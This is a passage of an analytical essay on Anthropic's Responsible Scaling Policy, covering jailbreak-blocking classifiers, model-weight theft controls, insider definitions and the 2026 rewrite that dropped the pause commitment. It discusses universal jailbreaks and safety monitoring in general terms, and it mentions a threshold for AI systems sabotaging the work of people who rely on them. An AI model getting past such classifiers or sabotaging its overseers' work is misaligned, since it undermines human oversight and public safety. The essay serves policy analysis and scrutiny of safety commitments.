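Making such a weapon is a long process with many steps that can fail, so Anthropic designed the deployment protections to prevent extended help rather than the release of single facts that anyone can look up. It worried most about universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that reliably get past its defences.

The main defence is Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI models that monitor users' requests and Claude's answers. To build them, Anthropic listed forbidden, borderline and clearly harmless uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers to block only the forbidden uses. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also runs slower monitoring as a backup and offers rewards to outsiders who report jailbreaks, which it aims to fix within days or weeks. It can exempt vetted organisations that do legitimate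 work in these fields. Anthropic admitted that testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and said it had identified remedies.

The security protections guard the model's weights, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without any classifiers. The company counted more than 100 new controls. For example, an employee who needs access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires after a limited time.

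The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights fill one terabyte and the limit is ten megabytes a second. A thief who had already broken in would need about 28 hours to copy them, or more than eleven days at one megabyte a second. A very large file is therefore easier to protect than a small one, because the security team has more time to notice the theft. Anthropic called its own limits preliminary and hoped to make them much tighter.

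Anthropic also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related jobs, just within the 5% to 10% range it had expected in its policy.

### The promise to define ASL-4

In 2023, supporters and critics had agreed that Anthropic would still have to define ASL-4. In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", and so on for later levels.

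Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, argued on the day of the release that the company had not done so. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), he wrote that the policy then in force did not define ASL-4, yet Anthropic was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model and announcing that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4. He published the piece on his newsletter and then in full on the EA Forum, and disclosed that he had received funding from the Omidyar Network, which had also invested in Anthropic.

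A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 text was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 rewrite, which had changed how the levels worked. After he published, the company added that its current policy defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely updated the article but replied that the original promise had also covered the tests that would give early warning of those thresholds.

Anthropic's replies are partly right. Since October 2024, "ASL" had meant a set of protections rather than a class of model, and Anthropic had stopped naming its tests in advance at any level. By the time it released Opus 4, it had also defined two thresholds beyond ASL-3. The weapons threshold was a model that could raise a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state weapons programme. The AI research threshold was a dramatic acceleration of progress.

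But the October 2024 rewrite had only postponed the promise, so the spokesperson had pointed to the wrong revision, or at least left out the most important one. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, just over seven weeks before it released Opus 4. In the changelog, the company said that dangerous abilities do not naturally come in discrete levels, so it made more sense to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections.

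A reader could easily have missed the change. On its public updates page, Anthropic described version 2.1 as minor and mentioned the new commitment to reconsider thresholds, but not the old one it replaced. Anthropic admitted the change in the changelog at the back of the policy. Lovely corrected his article to say that a marked-up PDF linked from the page did discuss the change.

Anthropic had also still not specified the protections for ASL-4. It expected the weapons threshold to require them and planned to say more in a future update. It now promised only to describe the protections for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. Version 1.0 would have required the company to think about ASL-4 one level in advance, when less was at stake. The new rule let it wait until a model was about to reach the threshold, when it would be under the most pressure to choose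 protections it already had.

One commenter on the EA Forum asked whether Anthropic had technically kept its word, because it had only treated Opus 4 *as if* it had reached ASL-3. That reading is possible, but Anthropic had adopted the precautionary rule because nobody could measure these abilities precisely, and it would be odd if the same uncertainty excused it from planning for the next level.

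Anthropic withdrew a promise shortly before it came due, but did not break the policy in force in May 2025. Lovely accepted that a company may update details as it learns. He wanted it to distinguish between clarifying a commitment and going back on one, and to clearly flag any change important enough to go to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The spokesperson objected to his suggestion that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, since the board had to approve every change after consulting the Trust. Lovely replied that the Trust seemed to be behind schedule. *TIME* had reported that the Trust would choose three of five directors by November 2024, and the company's website listed only four directors.

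The episode also makes it impossible to score Greenblatt's 2023 forecast about ASL-4, because he had assumed that no model would reach ASL-3 within two years. Anthropic had to treat a model as ASL-3 after about a year and a half, when it did not yet have the tests or safeguards he had asked about.

### The security change eight days before the release

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4. Anthropic called the update a minor revision of a footnote. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, posted on both forums on 23 May, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" was not how safety policies are supposed to work. A commenter raised the same change under Lovely's article, and Lovely thought it was the more significant of the two retreats.

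The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most people who might try to steal a model's weights, but not against everyone. The footnote changed which of the company's own people it had to worry about:

| Possible thief | Covered before 14 May 2025? | Covered afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Activists, criminal hackers and terrorist groups | Yes | Yes |
| Other companies' espionage teams | Yes | Yes |
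| State hackers who attack many targets with known methods | Yes | Yes |
| State hackers who specifically target Anthropic | No | No |
| About ten other groups with state-level resources | No | No |
| Employees with no access to systems that process the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | Yes | No |
| Insiders working for a state | Yes, except highly sophisticated ones | No |

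Anthropic calls employees who have such access, or can request it, "sophisticated insiders". The name is misleading because the definition depends on a person's access, not their skill.

The company argued that ASL-3 models did not call for protection against these people. The weapons threshold is about large numbers of amateurs getting help, and one employee who steals a model does not by himself give it to that many people. The company also saw little connection between theft and the dangers of a model that can do a junior AI researcher's job.

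Greenblatt was somewhat sympathetic to the argument about weapons, but he had several objections. Outsiders did not know how many employees the exemption covered, because Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights. If the exemption covered everyone who could work with the weights without going through a restricted interface, it might include a large share of the technical staff.

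The exemption could also weaken protection against outsiders. Criminal hackers often get into a company by taking over an employee's account. The policy still requires protection against criminals, but if Anthropic doesn't have to stop an employee with access from stealing the weights, it may also fail to stop a criminal using that employee's account. Staff would also lose a simple check. A security-minded employee could previously ask "Could I steal this?" and complain if the answer was yes, but under the new rule that answer might be acceptable.

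Greenblatt was more worried about future models than about Opus 4. ASL-3 security has to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold. He thought Anthropic might not have to strengthen it until AI was speeding up AI research about fivefold, by which time a stolen model could be extremely valuable to a careless developer or a hostile state. He wanted the stricter ASL-4 security to begin at the lower of the two research thresholds.

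He also suspected that Anthropic had been out of compliance before it changed the rule, because it had no obvious reason to lower the standard days before the release if its security already met it. He offered some innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or an optional late review might have found a problem that the company then covered with a stopgap. Outsiders could not tell which was true, and he thought that was a problem in itself.

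Karnofsky's later account lends the suspicion some support. He wrote that people inside Anthropic had disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it meant that even skilled employees with authorised access could not steal the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time the company turned out to have. Others thought it was never meant to stop such people. The wording before May fits the stricter reading better, since it excluded only highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders. This suggests that Anthropic changed the text at least partly because it could not do what the text appeared to require. It doesn't prove a breach, because the company could have used temporary measures.

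A LessWrong commenter asked why a company that spends so much on safety would resist better security. Another user answered that physical security is fairly easy, but protecting against the company's own researchers slows their work. In a strict version, a randomly chosen colleague would have to inspect any code run on the weights, and the offices would have no internet connection.

Greenblatt did not claim that the immediate danger was enormous. He guessed that the models of the time would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year if companies released them with no protections, and said that a temporary gap in security for Opus 4 wasn't that big a deal. He also thought that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely to have crossed the same threshold, with much worse protections. He objected that a policy people have to take on trust while the stakes are low will not be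 adequate when they are high.

### Is a cloud provider's executive an insider?

Anthropic runs Claude in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Microsoft, Oliver Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that this arrangement breached the company's policy. Zach Stein-Perlman had raised the issue more than two months earlier, and Habryka had already sent Anthropic a version of his argument.

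Habryka argued that the policy covers espionage teams at other companies, and that these include the cloud providers, which control the machines that hold the weights. Two of the providers also compete with Anthropic in AI. Data on a machine is very hard to protect from people who have physical control of it, and Anthropic had itself published a report on how much ordinary data centres would have to change to provide that protection. Habryka thought an attempt backed by senior executives at a provider would probably succeed, so Anthropic was not highly protected against a group that its policy covered.

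The policy excludes about ten very powerful groups, but Habryka did not think the cloud providers were among them. The providers would not need state backing or new hacking methods, and if companies like Amazon and Google counted, there would be far more than ten such groups.

He did not find the arrangement especially reckless, and wasn't even sure that better security at Anthropic would be good for the world. Another user suggested it might not be, because a company that expects rivals to steal its models has less reason to spend a hundred billion dollars on training one. Habryka said he mainly cared about whether the policy meant anything.

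Two people from Anthropic replied. Jason Clinton, the deputy head of information security, wrote that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, with no exceptions for cloud providers, but that he could not discuss particular partners. In its May report, Anthropic had also said that partners must have equivalent controls, including protections against their own insiders. Karnofsky instead said that the May change had put Habryka's scenario outside the policy because it involved sophisticated insiders. He also doubted that the cloud providers had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft.

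Habryka answered that nobody reads "insider" to include another company's staff. Karnofsky cited a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency and said it was natural to group together everyone with authorised access. He argued that they pose similar problems and that a company already has reasons to keep their number small. Habryka had asked between five and fifteen people, and none outside Anthropic shared Karnofsky's reading. Habryka put the chance that a neutral judge would agree with him at 75%.

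The policy's wording supports him. Anthropic attached the footnote about insiders to the words "internal employees" and covered partners under a separate heading for third-party environments.

Habryka and Karnofsky then argued about how many people the exemption covered. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky said he had meant only people with authorised access to the weights, few of whom worked at partner companies. Habryka pointed out that the footnote refers to access to *systems that process* the weights, which is much broader. Karnofsky conceded that he had read it more narrowly, and that even after asking around he did not know why Anthropic had worded it that way.

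This created a problem for his defence. If "sophisticated insider" covers everyone who can reach the machines, data-centre staff are exempt, but the exemption is far larger than Anthropic had led anyone to expect. If it covers only people with authorised access to the weights, most data-centre staff are not exempt, and Anthropic has to be highly protected against them. Karnofsky guessed that they would find it quite hard to take the weights, but said he was not personally confident of that.

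Habryka had the stronger argument about the text, but neither side proved its case on the facts. He had inferred the state of Anthropic's security from public information about ordinary data centres, and the company did not publish evidence that would have refuted him. He also thought an actual theft was unlikely. He estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk in the next year, and compared the potential scandal to the one over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

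Under another footnote in the policy, though, Anthropic resolves unintentionally ambiguous text by following the judgement of its chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, and tries to clarify the wording in the next update. Karnofsky promised to push for a clearer version. But for the six months between the May change and this exchange, outsiders had been relying on a security commitment whose scope one of the policy's main advisers had misread.

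### What the protections achieved

Karnofsky's 2026 account is the fullest description of what the policy did inside Anthropic. He was not neutral, since he had worked on the policy and was by then arguing for a version with fewer fixed commitments, but he reported failures as well as successes.

He called the defences against misuse a partial success, and believed that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak on these topics without something very like the policy. Researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because the policy required robust defences. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into products without making Claude slow or expensive, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked, and partners who offered Claude on their own platforms had to run them too. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions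 about what was dangerous, but a public goal with the leadership's support gave them a reason to cooperate.

Publishing the case for the protections also helped. Karnofsky wrote that when someone proposed weakening a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next report.

This is decent evidence for an argument a defender of the policy made in 2023, that a conditional pause can work by making a company prepare in time, even if it never pauses. Anthropic said that year that it had to hire much faster in security and other teams to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. Still, only the company can say what it would have done without the policy. Karnofsky himself was unsure whether robust defences on a few topics were worth the effort. The protections outlasted the version of the policy that produced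 them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2026 policy commits the company to keep at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever competitors do.

He thought the policy had mixed effects on security. It made Anthropic build up its security team faster, which he considered good. But it also made the company focus on preventing the theft of weights, especially by limiting outgoing data, perhaps at the expense of many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks. He thought Anthropic probably met the looser reading of the standard even without those limits. If so, the company had to do little new work to meet that reading, and could not have met the stricter one in time.

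Habryka doubted that the security would stop a serious attacker backed by a cloud provider's leadership. He also suspected, though not at all confidently, that the Microsoft deal had exposed the weights to less capable attackers. But he did not want Anthropic to promise more. He had long thought its security commitments were unrealistically aggressive, and people around the company had told him that security was too important for weaker commitments. By the end of the thread, Karnofsky had also come to think that such detailed commitments were probably a mistake. Habryka preferred that Anthropic write an explicit exception for the major cloud providers into the policy.

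## The February 2026 version and the case for dropping the pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) stated the pause commitment in its first sentence, but the version that replaced it on 24 February 2026 has no such sentence. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it the same day in a long post on LessWrong and the EA Forum. He had pushed for the change for about a year, and did not share the common feeling that it was necessary but sad.

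### What Anthropic removed and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does, and that if one company pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. The news site Semafor repeated an executive's blunter explanation to *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

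The policy now has two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and one of what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| If AI systems can ... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
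| Help expert teams make new weapons far more destructive than COVID-19 | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses, and advise governments on detecting such threats | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
| Sabotage the work of people who rely on them heavily | Report on the systems' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the systems will not do this in a way that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
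| Automate or dramatically speed up the best research | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and Risk Reports with outside review | A strong argument that covers leading states, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and the AI systems themselves |

Level 4 on RAND's scale means security that would stop state-level attackers from stealing a model.

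The gap between the two lists widens as the danger grows. At the first threshold, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously. At the last, it expects to lead the industry but says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. GovAI pointed out that the 2024 footnote about careless rivals had already made the stronger commitments conditional in principle. But Anthropic previously started from strong protections that it might lower if its rivals did less, whereas it now starts from weaker protections and will raise them only if its rivals do too or if it has a clear lead.

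Anthropic dropped some other commitments with less public attention. It no longer has a separate threshold for a model that can do a junior researcher's job. It had promised to make a written case that the risk was acceptable if a model reached that threshold. It also removed nuclear and radiological weapons and references to cyberattacks from the policy, where GovAI found no explanation for the change. The meaning of "catastrophic" changed too, from harms starting at thousands of deaths in 2023 to the most severe harms in Version 3.0, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems.

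Anthropic did not lower any existing protection, and it added two kinds of public document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, misuse and public policy, which Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic promises to grade its own progress and to try not to weaken a goal only because it cannot meet it.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal model that could pose significantly more risk than the public ones. Each report must give an overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. If a model is dangerous in absolute terms, Anthropic must acknowledge this even when rivals' models make its own contribution to the risk small. If it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because of what rivals are doing, it must compare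 itself with them and describe its efforts to warn the public and get regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report.

Outside review is required only if a report covers a model past the research threshold and its public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewer sees an almost complete version of the report and publishes an opinion. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, or be related to, live with or be in a relationship with anyone who works there.

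Karnofsky thought the threshold for review should ideally be somewhat lower. He defended the delay by arguing that outside review was untested and the stakes were high, since a reviewer would speak with authority about secrets Anthropic could not discuss in public. Independent reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees belong to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best able to do the work.

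### When Anthropic would still have to delay

Two commitments to delay survive in an appendix about competitors. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the research threshold.

The first applies only when Anthropic has clear evidence that it is in the lead. If it is about to finish such a model and its nearest rival is clearly a year behind, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment until it can. The duty lasts only as long as the lead. If the rival has almost caught up after ten months, Anthropic may go ahead even if the argument isn't ready.

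The second applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then match their protections, and delay until it does. If even one of these competitors can't make that argument, the duty doesn't apply. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to copy any rival's protection that is clearly better and no more expensive, but it need not delay anything to do so.

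Karnofsky thought these commitments mainly signalled Anthropic's intentions. A company rarely knows how well its rivals protect their models or what their unreleased models can do. He thought a stricter rule, such as pausing unless there was evidence that rivals were being careful, could force a very costly pause that nobody believed would help.

### The amendments of spring and summer 2026

Version 3.0 did not make clear whether Anthropic might pause in other situations. In version 3.1, the company added that it could. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even in cases the appendix does not cover, but it does not promise to pause.

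Version 3.2 strengthened the Trust, which can now request an outside review at any time and must approve the reviewers. Under version 3.0, the Trust and the board were only consulted on the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly.

Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The old test was whether a model could significantly help dangerous groups. The new test is whether it could replace a scarce expert, so that a well-funded team could design and use a weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. This is a higher bar for the model's capability, but the weapon now needs to be only about as destructive as COVID-19, whereas before it had to be far more destructive.

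Anthropic revised the research threshold in versions 3.1 and 3.4. A model now meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic sees or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. The normal rate here means the higher of the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much.

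The July revision excludes the case where AI tools make research dramatically faster but other factors, such as a chip shortage, slow it down by the same amount. Overall progress would then continue at the same pace, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. This is a reasonable way to define runaway acceleration, but AI would still be doing much of the research. Unless the models could also replace the research staff, neither compulsory outside review nor the commitments to delay would apply.

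Version 3.4 also changed who can check the reports inside Anthropic. In February, Anthropic had promised the unredacted reports to all employees with regular clearance and argued that they could object if the public version hid too much. It now promises them to at least 200 people. In return, it must disclose that each redaction exists.

### Was a pause ever the goal?

Karnofsky began his defence by saying that he and METR had wanted, in 2023, to make companies hurry to build protections by making it embarrassing to fall short of a published standard. They also wanted governments to have measures they could later require because companies had already tried them, and tests of dangerous abilities that would help people agree on when AI was becoming dangerous. He argued that none of this required unbreakable promises. A substantial voluntary pause was not a core goal, he wrote, and he had never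 wanted careful companies to slow down while others did not.

The record mostly supports what Karnofsky says about his own views. METR's proposal included an escape clause, and in *We're Not Ready* he had hoped for a broad agreement that would lead to regulation. One LessWrong commenter cited a later report of his on if-then commitments, in which companies promise to delay development if their protections are not ready. The commenter thought it would be odd if that promise had an unstated exception, "unless others are not delaying". But the same report suggests an escape clause for that situation.

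Karnofsky's account fits Anthropic's first policy less well, because version 1.0 had an exception only for extreme emergencies. He accepted that people could easily have read the policy as a commitment to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that reading.

### Security that Anthropic could not build in time

Anthropic had never fully defined the levels above ASL-3, but people generally understood that at the higher thresholds it would have to protect its models from state-backed thieves, and perhaps from state-backed jailbreakers too. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protections by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the company so much that the effect would be similar.

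He and Anthropic both cited RAND's report on model security. RAND wrote that its level 5, which is meant to stop the world's most capable attackers, is "currently not possible" and that reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because RAND's remark about level 5 does not show that level 4 was out of reach. Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 security for its most dangerous thresholds, and according to GovAI this is also what the old policy called ASL-4 security. For the claim that level 4 was out of reach, readers have to rely mainly on the judgement of Karnofsky, who knows the company's security work well but had already decided that the commitment was a mistake.

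Karnofsky's case about misaligned AI is better. Nobody knows how large that risk is or how to reduce it reliably, and some of the problems may appear only in very advanced systems. He thought researchers might solve them in time, perhaps with AI's help, but he was not confident enough to promise it. Critics could accept all of this and still conclude that Anthropic should have kept the pause commitment. The old policy set its standards by what would keep the risk low, and it required Anthropic to wait if it could not meet a standard in time.

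### The penalty for admitting danger

Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to slow down or stop if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky thought this could do the company extreme damage with little visible benefit to the public. He described enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the protections were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself. A Risk Report only has to describe the risk, whatever it is, so he expected honesty to be easier.

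This is a serious argument from someone who was there, and it confirms what critics had said since 2023 about letting a company judge itself. But the pressure came from both the penalty and Anthropic's power to decide whether it applied. Anthropic removed most of the penalty. It could instead have given the decision to someone else, such as the independent panel Simeon Campos had proposed. Reducing the penalty should make the company's assessments more honest, but that will not improve safety unless someone uses the information.

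Later events give Karnofsky some support. In its stock-market filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the research threshold. Under the old policy, that statement would have committed the company to security it did not expect to have. Nobody can know what it would have said then, and it still faces some pressure not to report crossing the threshold, because crossing it can bring outside review and a duty to delay. But Anthropic did make the uncomfortable admission once doing so no longer committed it to that security.

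### Goals that people can reach

Karnofsky also argued that a standard people think is impossible does not motivate them. The ASL-3 defences against misuse had been ambitious but achievable, and many teams worked to deliver them. He saw none of that urgency in the preparations for ASL-4. Staff could bet on long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope the requirements would not apply soon. He compared this with running a five-kilometre race, which he finishes faster when he tries to beat his own record than when he tries to beat the world record.

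Anthropic therefore chose its Roadmap goals differently. For each one, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked who would have to help, whether those people thought it was possible, and when the company might regret the promise because the effort would have done more good elsewhere. If Anthropic misses a goal, it will be embarrassed, its leaders will be annoyed, and performance reviews will reflect the failure. Karnofsky admitted that these consequences are a weaker threat than a halt to training. But he thought the old policy had worked mostly because everyone knew that the leadership publicly supported its goals, and he hoped that more realistic goals would make up for the weaker threat.

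One critic on LessWrong replied that voluntary ways of gathering information would not stop AI companies from rushing into danger. The critic argued that Risk Reports are not a meaningful check because they leave Anthropic free to do what it most wants, which is to keep training and releasing more powerful models.

Karnofsky agreed that nothing in the text forces a Risk Report or a Roadmap to be good. He expected outside pressure instead, from people comparing what different companies had published. That pressure could discourage lazy or evasive reports. It is less clear how it would work against a candid report which concluded that the risk was high and that Anthropic would continue anyway. Such a report would be good by the standards of version 3.0, and GovAI expected it to provoke much less reaction than breaking a pause commitment would have.

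Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) already reports one result. In February, the company set a goal of building an internal method of finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all its bug bounty participants combined. It had moderate confidence that it could do this by 1 January 2027. It built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it had run between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. This supports the claim that the goals are achievable. But Anthropic graded the result itself, and a research project that finishes almost three months early is not a hard test of its priorities. A goal it could meet only by postponing a profitable release would test them better.

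### What would a lone pause achieve?

The old policy assumed that evidence of a model's danger would be alarming enough that governments would act once Anthropic paused and published it. Karnofsky now thought this was a mistake, because a company loses the ability to show that a model is safe long before it can convince others that the model is dangerous. Anthropic had been in that position for months over the risk of biological weapons, partly because laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results were.

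Karnofsky expected that if Anthropic paused in the grey zone, people would think it was deluded, and other developers would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He thought some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, so he did not regard the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer to slow down together. He also thought the leader in a race can most credibly propose a draw, so a company that had fallen behind would have less influence.

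Karnofsky thought a unilateral pause could be right under some future conditions, which he had described in a private document that he might later adapt for publication. But he had very little confidence that he could turn them into a rule, since so much depended on the politics and on who would find the evidence convincing. For now, outsiders cannot hold Anthropic to these conditions.

One commenter objected that developers are cautious or incautious because of what they do, so a company that moves as fast as it can to keep up with a reckless one can no longer reasonably be called cautious. This is right about speed, which is what a pause limits. But two companies moving at the same speed can have different protections, and Anthropic has promised to keep its own at ASL-3 or better. It promises much less at the highest thresholds, however, so its claim to be the careful company there would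 rest mostly on what it chose to do at the time.

The same commenter wanted at least one company to remain committed to proving that its models posed little risk, so that releasing a model without such proof would not look like standard practice. Another commenter doubted that Anthropic could persuade others to follow recommendations it did not follow itself, and compared it to someone who preaches veganism but eats meat.

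Zvi Mowshowitz later questioned whether Anthropic needs to be in front. The company says it wants a "race to the top", in which it shows that good safety practices are possible and its competitors copy them. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* noted that Dario Amodei admits this can also work from second place. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's own practices were still far from adequate, so he did not think spreading them justified a faster race to build superintelligence. Karnofsky would presumably reply that a company loses influence as it falls behind, but that is a reason to avoid falling far behind, which a short pause might not cause.

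One commenter also objected that Anthropic might not have to pause alone, because regulation already exists. Karnofsky had written that no government was close to requiring ambitious protections or a pause under stated conditions. The commenter quoted the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which a company will proceed with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. California and New York also require developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The commenter asked how this differed from the regulation that would have made Anthropic keep its commitment.

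The Code contains the principle that Karnofsky said was missing, but the commenter also noted that companies use frameworks like Anthropic's to decide what is acceptable. If every company sets its own limit, a careful company can still end up stopping alone. The European rule therefore weakens Karnofsky's description of the law more than it weakens his argument about competition. The February rewrite did not release Anthropic from its legal duties, because it handles those in a separate compliance framework.

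Other critics said that Anthropic could influence political support, not just observe it. One wanted Amodei to say loudly that a pause was possible and desirable, and that competition was forcing his company to abandon good safety measures. Another complained that Karnofsky had buried his most important sentence, that "we can't leave this up to the companies", deep in a long post. A defender answered that Anthropic was trying to use the new policy to encourage outside audits and legislation, by publishing recommendations and seeking independent reviewers.

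### GovAI's assessment

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, disliked the new version at first and became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options when it could not meet its own standards:

- Keep the commitment and pause, which in the company's view would mean falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research.
- Keep the commitment and invoke the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.
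- Drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures.

They preferred the third, because they thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping a commitment that nobody would follow. They also valued the new information about internal models, which can be dangerous before release.

Williams and Freund still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. The old commitment had made going ahead without enough protection more damaging to the company's reputation, and an actual pause might have moved others to act. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and they worried that some would use Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own promises without publishing anything like its Risk Reports.

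GovAI's most useful criticism was that Anthropic could have promised more on its own without giving up much. It could have set a minimum budget or staff for its Roadmap goals, or required the board to approve any deployment above a set capability level. Neither promise would depend on competitors or unsolved science, so Karnofsky's arguments against rigid commitments hardly apply to them. GovAI also thought that if collective action was the real problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it had.

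Anthropic has since done more of this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company's October Roadmap includes a plan for a policy framework on how fast AI research should go and which models are too dangerous to release.

### Should the community have argued for a slowdown instead?

The rewrite also reopened an older argument over what people concerned about AI should have done in the previous three years. Oliver Habryka recalled that in 2023 many people, including him, wanted to tell governments that AI was already progressing too fast and that they should limit the computing power used to train new models. Others thought it was too early for this. They wanted to build tests that would show when AI was dangerous, and get companies and governments to commit to acting on the results.

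Habryka estimated that the second plan had absorbed around 60% of the community's talent and funding, and said that testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research had become the most prestigious places to work. Anthropic had now dropped the best-known company commitment. He also claimed that politicians had shown less interest in conditional rules than in direct ones.

Karnofsky accepted part of this. He agreed that support for slowing AI down as far as safety required had been much weaker than he had hoped, and that some of the original hopes for these policies now looked untenable, though he did not consider the matter completely settled. But he thought the same evidence was an even stronger argument against campaigning for an immediate pause. He had seen almost no political interest in limiting the size of training runs. Laws that mentioned computing power used it to decide which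 companies had to report to the government.

Habryka answered that he had never expected much support, and that the world had turned out close to his 2023 forecast, or slightly better. He would have supported a short pause because it would have made later pauses easier, though he had not thought it would be useful by itself. He would have chosen to stop at about the capability level he expected AI to reach in early 2027.

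The laws that governments passed support Karnofsky's position. California, New York and the European Union all required safety frameworks, and none limited training. But if most of the effort had gone into frameworks, this result would be expected, so it does not show how an equally large campaign for a slowdown would have done. Karnofsky's own explanation was that the political mood had changed. He and METR had proposed these policies in 2023, soon after leading scientists first warned publicly about catastrophic AI and just before the British summit, when aggressive regulation seemed more likely than it has since.

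Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had called these policies "pauses done right", agreed that people should now put less faith in his original argument. That argument depended on company promises turning into regulation, which he thought had become extremely unlikely. He saw version 3.0 as a move to a strategy based on transparency.

A senior METR staff member disputed Habryka's description of the organisation. They wrote that METR's main purpose had always been to continually assess how dangerous current AI systems were and to inform the world as a neutral expert body, without trying to persuade. They conceded that they might have emphasised conditional commitments more in the past. They also denied that METR had drawn many experienced people away from other safety work, saying that only two or three of its employees had previously held full-time jobs in technical AI safety.

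Another user replied by naming 14 METR staff who had been part of the AI safety community for years and would probably have worked on something related if METR had not existed. The METR employee went through the list and argued that most had been students, part-time researchers or grantmakers, or had worked in non-technical jobs. Both could be right, because they were counting different things. Habryka's claim was about the community's talent in general, so the longer list is closer to what he meant.

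A third commenter thought Habryka had overstated the share of effort spent on testing and commitments, and said that METR and Apollo had moved away from that strategy at least a year earlier. Habryka stood by his rough estimate. He appreciated that METR's staff had begun openly calling for regulation, but was confused about how its current research was supposed to make the world safer.

One commenter, apparently Ryan Greenblatt, told Habryka that his view of these policies had held up better than their own, and planned to write about how they had been wrong. The comment compares the two people's opinions in an earlier post, which fits their 2023 dialogue, where Greenblatt was the more hopeful of the two. The commenter still disagreed with significant parts of what Habryka was now saying about strategy.

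### Pausing without a promise

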